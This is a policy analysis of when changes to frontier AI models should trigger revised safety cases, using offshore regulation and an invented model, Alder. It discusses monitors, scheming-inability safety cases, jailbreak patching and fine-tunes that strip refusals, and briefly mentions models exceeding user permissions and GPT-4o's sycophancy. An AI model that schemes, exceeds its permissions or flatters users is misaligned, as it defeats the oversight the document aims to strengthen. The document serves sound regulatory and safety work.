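The first prominent accusation under SB 53 concerned a model's risk classification. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had published a system card, so nobody doubted that the release needed a report. It had also decided to treat the model as "High" in cybersecurity under its own policy. The Midas Project said that this rating required safeguards against misalignment, that OpenAI had not put them in place, and that it had therefore failed to comply with its published framework.

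OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It argued that the safeguards were necessary only if a model had both high cyber capability and the ability to act autonomously for long periods, and that this model had not shown such autonomy in the available tests. It acknowledged that the policy's wording was ambiguous, though the Midas Project thought it was clear. The dispute shows how hard it is to enforce a rule that a company has written for itself, because the company can usually offer a plausible reading in its own favour. A regulator that had accepted the framework beforehand might have asked for clearer wording.

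### Who decides, and must release wait?

| Rule or policy | Who decides whether a change counts | What triggers action | Must release wait? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, deliberate change | Developer | The justification for acceptable risk is materially undermined | Yes, for the developer's assessment and report, but not for the AI Office's acceptance |
| EU Code, regular update | Developer | Six months since the last report on a top model, with three exceptions | No |
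| California's SB 53 | Developer, under its published framework | A new or substantially modified frontier model | Only until the developer publishes its report |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developer, unless the state makes rules | A new or substantially modified frontier model | Only until the developer publishes its report |
| Federal framework | National Security Agency, for which models it covers | Cyber capability above a classified threshold | Officially no, but OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request |
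| Anthropic's policy | Anthropic | Three to six months, or a significantly more capable model | Not for the regular report |
| OpenAI's stage reviews | OpenAI | A move from research to staff use, or from staff use to release | Yes, for OpenAI's own review |
| Google DeepMind's policy | Google DeepMind | First outside release, or a later version with meaningful new capabilities | Yes, for an internal decision if the model reaches a critical level |

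## Which changes to an AI model would require a revised safety case?

A change to an AI model would require a revised safety case if it altered the basis on which the regulator accepted the existing one. This is the offshore test for a material change, and it applies fairly easily to AI because it concerns the argument for safety, regardless of the type of system. No regulator formally accepts safety cases for AI models yet, so researchers' proposals are the main guide to how such a rule might work.

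### Why the answer depends on the argument

NOPSEMA's *Safety case lifecycle management* (2025) gives two offshore examples. An operator that turns a little-used storeroom into a gym would not usually have to submit a revised safety case. An operator that permanently disables an unreliable shut-off valve on the seabed would have to, because its existing case identifies the valve as critical to safety.

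An AI developer would also have to start from what its safety case relies on. Suppose a developer argues that its model is too weak to help people break into computers, because it failed nearly all of a set of simulated attacks. Better scaffolding undermines this argument, because a model that failed with basic tools may succeed with good ones. Removing the model's content filter doesn't affect the argument, which doesn't rely on the filter.

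The second developer admits that its model can carry out the attacks and argues that filters stop people from using it for them. Removing a filter invalidates that argument. Improving the scaffolding matters much less, provided the filters still check everything that passes through it.

This test works only if the safety case is clear about what it covers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examined an argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend). The reviewers could not tell whether the case covered only the language model or also its scaffolding, memory and tools, so anyone who later gave the model a new tool would not have known whether the argument still applied.

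The reviewers also pointed out that the case relied on the model lacking abilities that make a product more useful, such as awareness of its own situation. Google DeepMind was therefore trying to add some of the abilities whose absence the case relied on. The reviewers recommended that such a case explain which observed behaviour would invalidate it.

### Four possible triggers

A regulator could choose a simpler rule than the offshore test, but each option would make mistakes.

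| Trigger | Possible rule | A dangerous change it could miss | A harmless change it could catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | Training has used 10% more computation | A fine-tune on a few hundred examples that removes refusals | A long training run after which every test result stays within its limit |
| Measured capability | The score on a hacking test has risen by five points | The removal of a filter, which leaves the score unchanged | A higher score in a model whose case already assumes that it can hack |
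| Kind of change | The developer has changed the weights, tools or filters | An old instruction that returns to the system prompt by accident | A new tool that converts currencies |
| Affected claims | A condition in the safety case no longer holds | A change with an effect that nobody tested for | A trivial breach of a limit that the developer set too tightly |

A list of the kinds of change that require a revised safety case is the easiest rule to follow, but changes of the same kind can have very different effects. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compared about 60,000 scored answers from six models, with and without several types of scaffolding. Having several copies of a model work together lowered the average safety rate by only 0.8 percentage points, or about one extra unsafe answer in 119. Another type, which splits a task into pieces and combines the results, lowered scores on tests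 of truthfulness and social bias but improved them on tests of needless refusal. These tests did not measure whether scaffolding makes a model better at dangerous tasks, so they give little support to a safety case that argues the model is too weak to be dangerous.

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes that American government agencies that use AI to make decisions should have to explain an update publicly depending on its effects. An agency would have to do so if, for example, the update substantially changed how often the system approved disability benefits, or affected some groups differently from others. The paper rejects full legal process for every minor adjustment because that would freeze the use of AI. A test based on effects suits agencies well because an approval rate is easy to measure.

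The trigger based on affected claims fits the offshore test best, but it is the hardest to apply because someone has to work out which claims an update affects. The update's purpose is a poor guide to which claims those are. In *Where Did the Update Go?*, Usama and Qadir (2026) trained models for narrow purposes and counted how many of their answers changed on other subjects. After training on medical questions, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, changed 22% of its medical answers and 10% of its answers on everything else. Only a third of the changed answers were medical, because most of the test questions were on other subjects. Accuracy on those other subjects moved by about one point, because the improvements and the new mistakes almost cancelled out.

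In another experiment, Usama and Qadir taught models to file science and technology news under business. Business was always option C in the training questions, so the models partly learned to choose C. About 90% of the changed answers had nothing to do with classifying news, and accuracy on other subjects fell by 7 to 11 points.

These results come from multiple-choice questions, and a frontier model may behave differently. They still suggest that a developer who changes a model's weights should retest every claim in the safety case, even those that seem unrelated to the update.

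### A worked example

Alder is an invented AI model that answers questions and writes software for the public. The figures and default answers below are illustrative. A regulator has accepted Alder's safety case, which contains three claims.

| Claim | Evidence | The claim holds only while |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Alder is too weak to break into a well-defended network without expert help | It completed 2% of simulated attacks, with one attempt at each and no internet access | It completes fewer than 10%, with the tools and computation that users have |
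| 2. Alder's safeguards stop novices from getting serious help with biological weapons | It complied with 50 of 1,000 dangerous requests, and a separate filter blocked 49 of those 50 answers | No more than two in 1,000 dangerous requests get a harmful answer |
| 3. Alder stays within the permissions that users give it | It exceeded them in four of 10,000 test tasks, and a monitor stopped it each time | It exceeds them in no more than ten of 10,000 tasks, and the monitor checks every task |

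The developer sorts each change into one of three categories. It enters a "record only" change in a register and goes ahead. For a "notify" change, it also sends the regulator a description and test results by the day of release, unless the change is urgent. For a "wait" change, it submits a revised safety case and releases the change only after the regulator accepts it. The table gives a default and then the facts that could alter it, as OEUK's offshore guidance does.

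| Change | Default | Main reason | What could alter the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further-trained checkpoint | Wait | The evidence for all three claims comes from the old weights | Notify, if the regulator has approved the tests in advance and every result stays within its limit |
| Fine-tune on one narrow task, such as tax forms | Notify | Refusals may weaken a little, but the filter and monitor remain | Wait, if a claim's limit no longer holds or the data concerns hacking or biology |
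| Urgent fix to refusals | Notify within 24 hours after release | The fix restores claim 2 | Record only, if the case already describes the patching procedure; wait, if the fix also loosens another safeguard |
| Removed filter | Wait | Claim 2 relies on the filter | Notify, if a replacement has passed the same attacks by skilled testers |
| Internet access | Wait | The tests for claim 1 excluded it, and mistakes under claim 3 could now reach outside systems | Notify, if Alder can only read a short list of approved sites |
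| Ten times more computation per answer | Wait | The tests for claim 1 allowed one attempt | Record only, if the original tests already used that much |
| Compressed version that is cheaper to run | Notify | It is probably no more capable, but its weights are different | Wait, if refusals weaken or the developer plans to publish the weights |
| Edit to the system prompt | Record only | Most edits concern tone or format | Wait, if the edit removes or contradicts an instruction that a claim relies on |

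Claim 2 shows why the removed filter and the narrow fine-tune have different defaults. Without the filter, all 50 harmful answers would reach users, which is 25 times the limit. A narrow fine-tune would probably do much less damage, because harmful compliance changed by only a few percentage points in most of the experiments on single-task datasets. If Alder complied with 80 requests instead of 50 and the filter still blocked 98% of the answers, one or two would get through.

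However, training on school maths problems raised one real model's harmful compliance by at least 23 points. A rise of that size would let five or six harmful answers past Alder's filter, and the developer would have to wait. The developer can only detect such a rise by testing, so it must run the tests even when the default is "notify".

Suppose the extra computation gives Alder ten attempts at each simulated attack, with a 2% chance of success each time. If the attempts are independent, Alder will succeed at least once in about 18% of cases, which is above the 10% limit in claim 1. The true figure would probably be lower, but finding out how much lower would require running the test.

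A developer that expects to offer more computation later could avoid the wait by testing the model with that amount at the start. The EU's *Code of Practice* (2025) similarly calls for a safety margin that allows for possible improvements in capability after the assessment.

The Code's exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models supports lighter treatment of the compressed version. But a cheaper model lets an attacker afford more attempts, so Alder's developer should recheck claim 1 as well as the refusals.

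The developer might also want to record a new filter from another supplier as a like-for-like replacement. NOPSEMA illustrates the danger with a fatal crane accident. Someone had replaced the main hoist motor with one that looked very similar and fitted in the same position but had different torque characteristics. A week later, the new motor failed as the crane lowered a 50-tonne piece of equipment, and a part broke loose and killed a crew member. A new filter could likewise fit into Alder's software but miss attacks that the old one caught.

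### A register with a fixed baseline

The defaults cover one change at a time, so the developer also needs a register that adds up the changes. Suppose Alder scores 40 on a broad test of hacking skill. The developer may release an update without approval if it raises the score by no more than 3% over the previous version.

| Version | Score | Rise over the previous version | Rise over the accepted version |
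|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 40.0 | | |
| Update 1 | 41.2 | 3% | 3.0% |
| Update 2 | 42.4 | 3% | 6.1% |
| Update 3 | 43.7 | 3% | 9.3% |
| Update 4 | 45.0 | 3% | 12.6% |
| Update 5 | 46.4 | 3% | 15.9% |

All five updates pass, but together they raise the score by almost 16%. A second limit, set at 10% above the accepted version's score, would block the fourth update until the developer had submitted a revised case. The baseline should change only when the regulator accepts a new case, because otherwise the developer could reset it with every release.

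*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers a safety case template that only partly addresses this problem. The top claim is that a system "remains acceptably safe after update U". One supporting argument is that tests show no statistically significant degradation compared with the previous version or an alternative system. A developer that always compares against the previous version can repeat the drift in the table. The paper also proposes ongoing safety indicators with limits declared in advance, which would catch some of the drift if the limits stayed fixed.

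Usama and Qadir have proved a related limit on how much a model's answers can change over several updates. For each update, they count the questions that fall outside its declared subject and get a different answer. If these make up at most 3% of all questions for each of five updates, the total drift outside all five subjects is at most 15%. It reaches 15% only if each update changes the answers to different questions and no later update changes them back. After about 33 such updates, the limit would be 100% and would no longer restrict drift. The result also ignores changes inside the declared subjects, so after updates on medicine, law, tax and programming, it might exclude a large part of what people ask.

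A register can describe changes to scaffolding, the software around a model, much more precisely than changes to weights. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026), a paper on AI agents used in lending, points out that a company can compare two versions of this software, name each edit and restore the old version. A change to the weights has no separate parts to name. In the system the paper describes, every version had a digital fingerprint, and the records were chained together so that a check would detect whether any had been deleted or reordered. All 43,814 records from the experiments passed. The check can show that nobody tampered with the register, but an inspector still has to ask whether the developer ran the right tests.

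### Which updates could a regulator approve in advance?

Change control plans for medical devices rely on the device having a bounded purpose. A general-purpose model has no such purpose, so a regulator could not sensibly approve "better answers" in advance. But some parts of an AI system do have one. A biological weapons filter only decides whether to block or allow each message, and the developer can measure how often it is wrong. A plan could therefore let Alder's developer retrain the filter every week, as long as each new version caught at least as many test attacks as the accepted version and blocked no more than a stated share of harmless messages.

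Usama and Qadir propose a way to check that an update has stayed within such a plan. Before training, the developer publishes a digital fingerprint of the subject it intends to change, so that it cannot redefine that subject afterwards. It then runs the old and new models side by side on ordinary traffic and counts the decisions that differ outside the subject. The developer doesn't need to know which decisions are correct. If the update changes nothing outside the subject, 172 questions are enough to show with 95% confidence that it has changed less than 2% of those decisions.

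Updates trained in the usual way changed too much to pass. When the researchers also trained the new model to match the old one's decisions on a sample of ordinary prompts, several types of update could meet a 5% limit in a check on a few hundred to a few thousand questions.

The method failed on open-ended chat. When the researchers changed only how the prompts were batched, the same model gave substantively different responses 11% to 21% of the time, which is too much background variation for any update to pass. This is a serious limit because people mainly want open-ended answers from a chatbot.

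A low overall limit on changed decisions could also miss rare dangers. If one request in 1,000 concerns weapons, a model that used to refuse all of them could start answering all of them and still change only 0.1% of its decisions. A plan would need a separate limit for dangerous requests, and a test that includes enough of them to measure the change. With that addition, it could probably cover filter retraining, patches against new jailbreaks and some compressed versions, but hardly a new general-purpose checkpoint, which is meant to change how the model answers almost everything.

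### Who should classify a change?

The developer would have to classify each change first, because it knows what it has changed and may release several updates in a week. But it also gains the most from a low category. It may also misclassify a change in good faith, as an engineer at San Onofre could have done by trusting the supplier's calculations.

NOPSEMA reduces this problem by telling operators to define in the safety case which changes they can manage alone and which need a revised case. The regulator therefore sees the classification rules before it accepts the case. If Alder's table of defaults were part of its accepted case, the developer could not quietly loosen it.

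Someone would still have to check that the developer followed its rules. Suppose the developer records 1,000 changes in a year and puts ten of them in too low a category. An inspector who examines 50 changes at random has about a 40% chance of finding at least one of the ten. Examining 200 raises the chance to about 90%. Inspectors could improve their chances by concentrating on changes whose results fell just inside a limit, and on "record only" entries that nobody outside the company has seen.

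An independent audit is more thorough but takes longer. For *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, six people each spent about a day a week for three months reviewing one safety case, or roughly four months of full-time work in total, without the engineering documents that would normally support a case. At that pace, auditors could check a year's classifications but not examine every checkpoint before release.

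Change logs take little effort to publish, but a company can leave out the important part. *Silent Revision* (2026) compared successive versions of developers' safety policies with the companies' accounts of the changes. Anthropic's announcement of its Risk Reports gave the new schedule but did not mention that the company had dropped the trigger based on a fourfold increase in effective computation. In another case, the company wrote in its change log only that it was "adjusting" how often it made updates, without specifying whether they would be more or less frequent. Other logs were more open, and at least one explicitly described a change as weakening a rule. Anyone can find omissions about a policy by comparing two versions word by word, but an omission about a model's weights would be much harder to find.

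Outsiders can detect some unannounced changes to the models themselves. *You've Changed* (2025) describes a method that compares samples of a model's text and estimates the probability that the model has changed. The method worked on a series of OpenAI models without access to their weights. It cannot show what caused a change in an application's behaviour or whether the change is dangerous, but it could alert an inspector to an update that is missing from the log.

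If a regulator could carry out only one of these checks, inspecting a sample of the register's entries would probably be the best choice. It tests the developer's reasoning as well as its conclusions, and the developer can't know in advance which entries the inspector will pick.

### When someone else changes the model

A customer who fine-tunes a model can undermine its safety case without the original developer or the regulator knowing. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) suggests several ways to decide which customers should have legal duties. One is to impose duties on a customer only if "the conditions under which safety cases were developed no longer hold" for the modified model. This is close to the offshore test, but it applies to a customer who did not write the safety case.

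The approach that Williams and colleagues sketch in more detail would apply only to customers who modify an already regulated model. A customer would have to register with the authority if it had knowingly made significant changes to the safeguards, or had other reasons to believe that the risk might be unacceptable, such as a warning from the original developer. Such a customer would also have to show either that its changes did not raise the risk to an unacceptable level or that it had added enough protection.

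The word "knowingly" exempts a hospital that has accidentally weakened a model's refusals by training it on discharge letters. That seems fair, but the model is just as unsafe. The original developer is better placed to deal with such cases if the fine-tuning happens on its own servers, because it can then retest each fine-tuned model automatically, reject training data about weapons and withdraw access from customers who break the rules.

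The developer can also allow for fine-tuning in the safety case from the start. Williams and colleagues call this allowance a buffer. For example, Alder's developer could fine-tune the model on 20 datasets like those its customers use and base claim 2 on the worst result. Only an unusual fine-tune would then fall outside the accepted case and need attention.

Williams and colleagues recommend that any new rules for original developers include a duty to deal with this risk. They would issue voluntary guidance for customers and watch for actual harm before regulating them, because there are so many customers and some are very small. This order makes sense for models that stay on the developer's servers, where the developer can still act if something goes wrong.

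This approach works much less well for open weights. Once a developer has published the weights, it can't monitor what people do with them, patch them or take them back. Williams and colleagues accept that many of the duties they propose for original developers would be impractical for open models. A safety case for open weights would have to assume that someone will remove the model's refusals and run it without filters. Alder's developer could not keep claim 2 in its present form, and would have to show that even the unprotected model adds little danger. Publishing the weights would therefore itself be a material change, and a regulator could not stop any later ones.

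The same problem exists in reverse when a provider updates a model that its customers have built into their own products. *Recursive Governance* (2026) observes that a customer's ordinary change control will not catch the update, because the customer has changed nothing. It proposes that the customer suspend any affected AI agent until the agent passes a new validation, with no waivers for agents in the paper's first two tiers. This would be safe but disruptive if the agent did essential work. Providers could reduce the disruption by keeping the old version available while customers test the new one.

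### Would approval delay safety fixes?

A developer that discovers a flaw in its safeguards should fix it immediately. Australian regulations allow 30 days to assess a revised offshore safety case, and British operators must submit theirs three months ahead. If an AI developer had to wait that long, anyone who had heard about a new jailbreak could use it in the meantime. Regulators should therefore not require approval before every safety fix. They can avoid the delay by accepting the developer's procedure for making fixes as part of the safety case.

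*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how this could work for a hypothetical AI assistant. Its developer keeps paying people to find jailbreaks after release and buys any on the black market that an amateur could afford. It adds each new jailbreak to the training data and updates the assistant and its filters every 24 hours. It also keeps estimating the risk, and undertakes to correct the system within a set time (one month, as a placeholder) if the estimate starts rising towards the limit.

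A regulator that accepted this case would have accepted the daily patches too, so each patch would need only an entry in the register. Stopping the patches would be a material change, because the case depends on holes being closed quickly.

Some emergencies will fall outside any agreed procedure. British offshore rules let the operator reduce the risk first and notify the regulator within 24 hours. Australia's rules are stricter, and an operator that urgently needs to depart from its safety case must get consent from the regulator, NOPSEMA. NOPSEMA gives consent only in extraordinary circumstances, and refuses if it expects a significant new risk or if the operator could have planned the change properly.

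The condition about new risk is worth copying because a hurried update can do harm even when it is meant to protect. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The external reviewers of DeepMind's safety case use this example to show how much damage one accepted change can do.

An emergency rule for Alder could therefore let the developer immediately tighten a filter, switch off a tool or return to the accepted version. Retraining would need more care because it can change answers on unrelated subjects. The developer might release a retrained model to a small share of users, test all three claims within a week and withdraw the model if any of them failed. This rule would have allowed OpenAI to withdraw the sycophantic GPT-4o update without waiting for approval.

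## How often would an AI safety case need a full review?

A full review every six to twelve months would probably suit a frequently updated AI model, if it covered both the service people use and the safety system behind it. Reviewing each checkpoint on its own schedule would cost far more and would miss problems that outlast any one version.

### What should the clock attach to?

An offshore safety case and its review date apply to the whole installation, even if the company replaces most of the platform's pumps and valves over 25 years. For AI, they could apply to one checkpoint, a model family, a deployed service or the safety system that a developer uses for all its models.

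An AI checkpoint probably wouldn't stay in service long enough to reach a five-year review. Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and retired it 14 months later, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. The company gives an earliest retirement date one year after launch for most of its current models.

A model family lasts longer than any one model in it, but it may share safeguards with other families. Anthropic deployed Sonnet 5.5 with the same protections against chemical and biological misuse as Opus 5, which belongs to a different family. A review of the Sonnet family would have to leave out those protections or repeat work already done for Opus.

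The closest equivalent of an offshore platform is a deployed service, meaning a model together with its safeguards, tools and users. A review schedule for the service would also cover tools added after a model's release. On 19 August 2026, for example, Anthropic launched a tool that lets a model operate a web browser and made it available for five models already in use (Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026)). One of them, Opus 4.8, had been released almost 12 weeks earlier.

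The shared safety system also needs a review, as a failure at Anthropic shows. From May 2025 until April 2026, the filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons did not run on 133 million contractor chats, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Anthropic launched at least five models during those 11 months. Because the gap was in a system they shared, a check of only what was new in each model could easily have missed it.

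Anthropic disclosed the gap in its regular Risk Report of August 2026, but this is only weak evidence that such reviews work. The gap had ended in April, so the August report cannot have prompted the repair. The filters were also still off in February, when Anthropic published its first Risk Report.

It is probably best to give each service its own review schedule, with a single review of the parts that several services share. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) allows something like this, since a Risk Report may analyse similar models together if the company justifies the grouping. Outside reviewers should examine those justifications closely, because a group could hide an old model with weaker refusals than the others.

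### Scaling down the five-year review

AI models change much faster than oil platforms, so one could scale down the offshore review interval, but the result depends on what is scaled.

| Basis for scaling | Offshore starting point | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of service life | Five years out of 25, or one fifth | 2.4 months, for a model served for one year |
| Number of changes | Five years out of the 6.25 between material changes, or 0.8 of a change | 20 days, if every launch is material and launches are 25 days apart |
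| Growth in capability | None, because a platform does not become more capable | 7.6 months, for a fourfold rise in effective computation |

The second row uses HSE's illustration of four material changes in 25 years, and Anthropic's average gap between launches in 2026.

The third row uses the trigger that Anthropic used in 2024, fourfold growth in effective computation. In a footnote on another subject, the company's current policy gives an example in which effective computation grows ninefold in a year. At that rate, fourfold growth takes log 4 ÷ log 9, or 0.63 of a year (7.6 months). If AI research sped up until effective computation grew 81-fold in a year, the interval would halve to 3.8 months.

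The longest of these intervals is more than 11 times the shortest, and none reflects how long a fault can safely go unnoticed. If a fault appears at a random moment and only the review can find it, it will go unnoticed for half the interval on average, which is three months with reviews every six months and about five weeks with reviews every 2.4 months.

Shorter intervals are therefore safer in theory, but a good review takes time. Outside reviewers needed three months to review Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming. At that pace, a developer with a 2.4-month interval would have to start each review before finishing the last.

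In 2024, Anthropic's policy called for evaluations every three months. The company finished one round three days late and extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work, according to its published policy history (Anthropic, 2026). Some of its evaluations had also left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several answers. Anthropic has an interest in fewer deadlines, but its explanation is plausible because hurried testers are likely to underestimate a model's capabilities.

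Six months is therefore about the shortest practical interval for a full review. A year is about the longest that makes sense, because by then many of the models covered by the previous review will be close to retirement.

### One developer's releases in 2026

The table lists Anthropic's model launches from its *Release notes* (2026), except that the November date comes from Releasebot's *Claude Developer Platform Updates & Release Notes* (2026). It omits Mythos Preview, which only selected users received in early April (*Behold Mythos!*). The last column shows what would have happened if a regulator had to accept each model before launch and reviewed them one at a time, taking 30 days for each.

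| Launch in 2026 | Model | Days since previous launch | Days from launch date to imagined decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Opus 4.6 | | 30 |
| 17 February | Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 48 |
| 16 April | Opus 4.7 | 58 | 30 |
| 28 May | Opus 4.8 | 42 | 30 |
| 9 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 12 | 48 |
| 30 June | Sonnet 5 | 21 | 57 |
| 24 July | Opus 5 | 24 | 63 |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 39 | 54 |
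| 22 September | Opus 5.5 | 21 | 63 |
| 28 September | Sonnet 5.5 | 6 | 87 |
| 7 October | Haiku 5.5 | 9 | 108 |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 33 | 105 |

The median gap was three weeks, and every gap was much shorter than Britain's three-month notice period. If Anthropic had started a three-month notice period on each model's actual launch date, five models would have been waiting in mid-October.

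Sending the notice earlier would not help much. An offshore operator can describe a compressor in detail before it buys one, but an AI developer three months from launch may still be training the model.

Only four of the 11 gaps were longer than even Australia's 30-day assessment. Under NOPSEMA's *Safety Case Assessment Policy* (2025), the regulator does not assess two revisions at once. If an operator submits a second before the first is decided, NOPSEMA replies that it cannot decide yet and proposes a timetable. With one safety case for all its models, Anthropic would have had the queue shown in the last column, and Fable 5.2 would have waited until 22 February 2027. The column assumes that the regulator accepts every revision the first time, whereas NOPSEMA accepted 82% of the revised cases it finished assessing in 2025.

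Separate cases for Opus, Sonnet and Fable would remove most of the queue, because successive versions within each family were 42 to 133 days apart. But the regulator would read about the shared filters several times.

The table counts every launch as a material change, which probably overstates the problem. It also leaves out new tools, retrained filters and edited prompts, some of which would need acceptance too.

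### Estimating a regulator's caseload

How many staff would a regulator need? The estimate below compares three systems:

- **Resubmission for each model.** The developer submits a full case at launch and again every 2.4 months until the model retires.
- **Resubmission for each service.** The developer submits its whole case for acceptance every six months, much as Australian operators do every five years.
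- **Review with selective acceptance.** The developer reviews the case every six months and sends in a summary, as British operators do every five years. The regulator formally accepts only material changes.

The estimate assumes five developers, each with one service. Each developer launches 12 models a year and serves each model for one year, so a model needs five full assessments under the first system. Three of the 12 launches are material changes, and the regulator has approved tests in advance for the other nine. Each developer also makes two material changes a year to tools or safeguards, for a total of five material changes. Under the first system, the full assessments already cover all the launches.

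A full assessment takes 80 working days, roughly the total time the six reviewers of DeepMind's case spent on it. The other workloads are guesses: 20 days to assess a material change, 10 to consider a review summary and 20 for an inspection, with four inspections of each developer a year. A full-time assessor works 220 days a year.

| Yearly work | Resubmission for each model | Resubmission for each service | Review with selective acceptance |
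|---|---|---|---|
| Full assessments | 300 | 10 | 0 |
| Assessments of material changes | 10 | 25 | 25 |
| Review summaries | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Inspections | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Total working days | 24,600 | 1,700 | 1,000 |
| Full-time assessors | 112 | 8 | 5 |

Most of the staff savings come from tying the review schedule to the service. Once the regulator has done that, giving up formal acceptance of the review saves only about three more staff. This is a much smaller gain than one would expect from the 2005 reform, and a government that wanted a formal decision every six months could fund one.

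Three hundred full assessments is almost three times the 109 safety cases that NOPSEMA received in 2025, of which 13 were new and 96 were revisions.

The number of assessors needed depends heavily on how many launches need acceptance. If all 12 did, the third system would need about nine assessors. A general-purpose checkpoint may also affect the evidence for every claim. If each material change therefore took the full 80 days, the number would rise to about 28. Sampling could reduce it. For a five-yearly revision, NOPSEMA always checks certain core requirements and examines at least three topics in detail, but it doesn't review every part of the case equally closely.

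### What a review would look for

Unlike checks on individual changes, which start from what the developer altered, a full review starts from the claims in the safety case, and reviewers check whether each is still true. They would therefore have plenty to examine even if the developer of Alder, the hypothetical model, had changed nothing for six months.

| What may have happened since the last review | What Alder's reviewers would do |
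|---|---|
| People have found new attack methods | Repeat the test of dangerous requests with the latest jailbreaks |
| Researchers have better ways of drawing out capability | Repeat the simulated network attacks with current scaffolding and more attempts |
| Alder or a similar model has been in an incident | Check whether the safety case covers what went wrong |
| People use Alder differently | Compare records of real use with the uses the case describes |
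| Other developers have better safeguards | List the differences, and add the safeguards or justify leaving them out |
| Older versions are still on sale | Run the same tests on the oldest version |

Some of the relevant changes have nothing to do with AI. Clymer and colleagues point out that other steps toward causing harm may become easier. For example, if laboratory equipment became cheaper and simpler to use, the same answer from Alder could help a novice more than it did a year earlier.

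Older models deserve particular attention because they can go a long time without a change that would trigger a check. In early December 2026, Anthropic's own platforms still offered 18 Claude models, including two that the company had marked for replacement. Attackers have had longer to study older models, and can choose whichever model has the weakest protection. But older models are usually less capable, so a successful attack may achieve less.

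A review can also revisit the developer's past decisions. Anthropic's policy requires the company to discuss in each Risk Report certain models it has deployed internally since the last report, and whether the decisions to deploy them still look reasonable given new information. Alder's reviewers could do the same with changes that the developer had recorded without telling the regulator. If several now looked dangerous, the rules for classifying changes would need revision.

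The reviewers need a cut-off date, but it cannot be as early as in a nuclear review. Anthropic's August report runs to 186 pages, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Its coverage ended on 15 July, before the release of Opus 5 (*Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, 2026), so even a one-month lag left out a major model. Anthropic's policy limits the lag to 30 days.

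### Dynamic safety cases

A safety case reviewed every six months could still be wrong for most of the time between reviews. A dynamic safety case is meant to help find errors sooner by connecting the argument to measurements of the system in use. *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* developed the idea with an example from aviation. In December 2024, Cârlan and colleagues adapted it to AI in *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI*, drawing on methods from self-driving cars.

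For Alder's third claim, that it stays within users' permissions, it could work like this:

1. The developer records what the claim relies on. Alder must exceed its permissions in no more than ten of every 10,000 tasks, and a monitor must check every task.
2. It turns each condition into a safety performance indicator, a regular measurement with a limit. Here the indicators are the rate of excesses and the share of tasks that the monitor checks.
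3. Software compares the measurements with the limits. If Alder exceeds its permissions in 20 of every 10,000 tasks, the software flags the third claim and every other part of the argument that depends on it.
4. People investigate, and then fix the model, restrict its use or revise the argument.

The recorded links matter because one change to a safety case can force many others, which *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* calls a "ripple effect". If Alder's developer had used the low rate of excesses to justify giving the model access to customers' email, a breach should flag that decision too.

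Demonstrations for frontier AI have been modest so far. Cârlan and colleagues applied their system to a template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous cyber capabilities. This shows that the system's parts fit together, but not that it would catch a real problem in time. Lee and colleagues, whose template includes similar indicators, say evidence should also have a timestamp and an automatic link to earlier versions, so nobody mistakes an old model's test result for a new one's.

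Other fields have gone further with some of the components. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, describes an automotive system, SMIRK, that combines a safety case with a monitor for unfamiliar inputs. It also describes a programme that monitors medical imaging AI at several healthcare facilities, where administrators can review cases if performance appears to fall. But *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots*, on robots that work alongside people, says practical applications of complete dynamic safety cases "remain scarce".

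Researchers have recently tried to make the signals more informative. *CUBICS* (2026) criticises existing monitors because they typically report only whether a system has violated a limit, not how confident anyone should be about the chance of failure. They also work less well when the situation is uncertain. For example, a car's monitor may be unable to detect whether it is raining hard enough for the rain limits to apply, and Alder's may be unable to distinguish a student's chemistry question from a poisoner's.

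*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) proposes using evidence from operation to raise or lower confidence in a safety argument as a whole. Subjective logic divides a judgement into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to one. A claim supported by only a few favourable observations keeps a high uncertainty score.

### When updating preserves a mistake

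Safety engineers have traditionally been suspicious of arguments that need frequent updates. *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) summarises the view that an argument was invalid to begin with if someone has to update it after the system enters service. That is too strict for AI, because a sound argument can fail when the model or its use changes. Some suspicion is still useful, because a developer could keep adjusting the numbers in an argument it ought to abandon.

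Combining test results with results from real use can also hide a problem. Before release, Alder exceeded its permissions in four of 10,000 test tasks. Suppose it then does so in ten of its first 5,000 tasks with real users, which is twice the permitted rate. Software that simply adds the two sets of results will find 14 cases in 15,000 tasks, or 9.3 per 10,000, and report that the claim still holds because the limit is 10. Someone has to notice if people use Alder differently from the testers, because the old results should then count for much less.

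A dynamic safety case also monitors only what its developers thought to measure, so it could have missed GPT-4o's sycophancy, as OpenAI's tests did. At Anthropic, an indicator of how many dangerous requests the filters caught would have missed the contractor chats, because those chats did not go through the filters. An indicator of the share of all chats that were filtered would have revealed the gap, but only if the total included contractors' chats.

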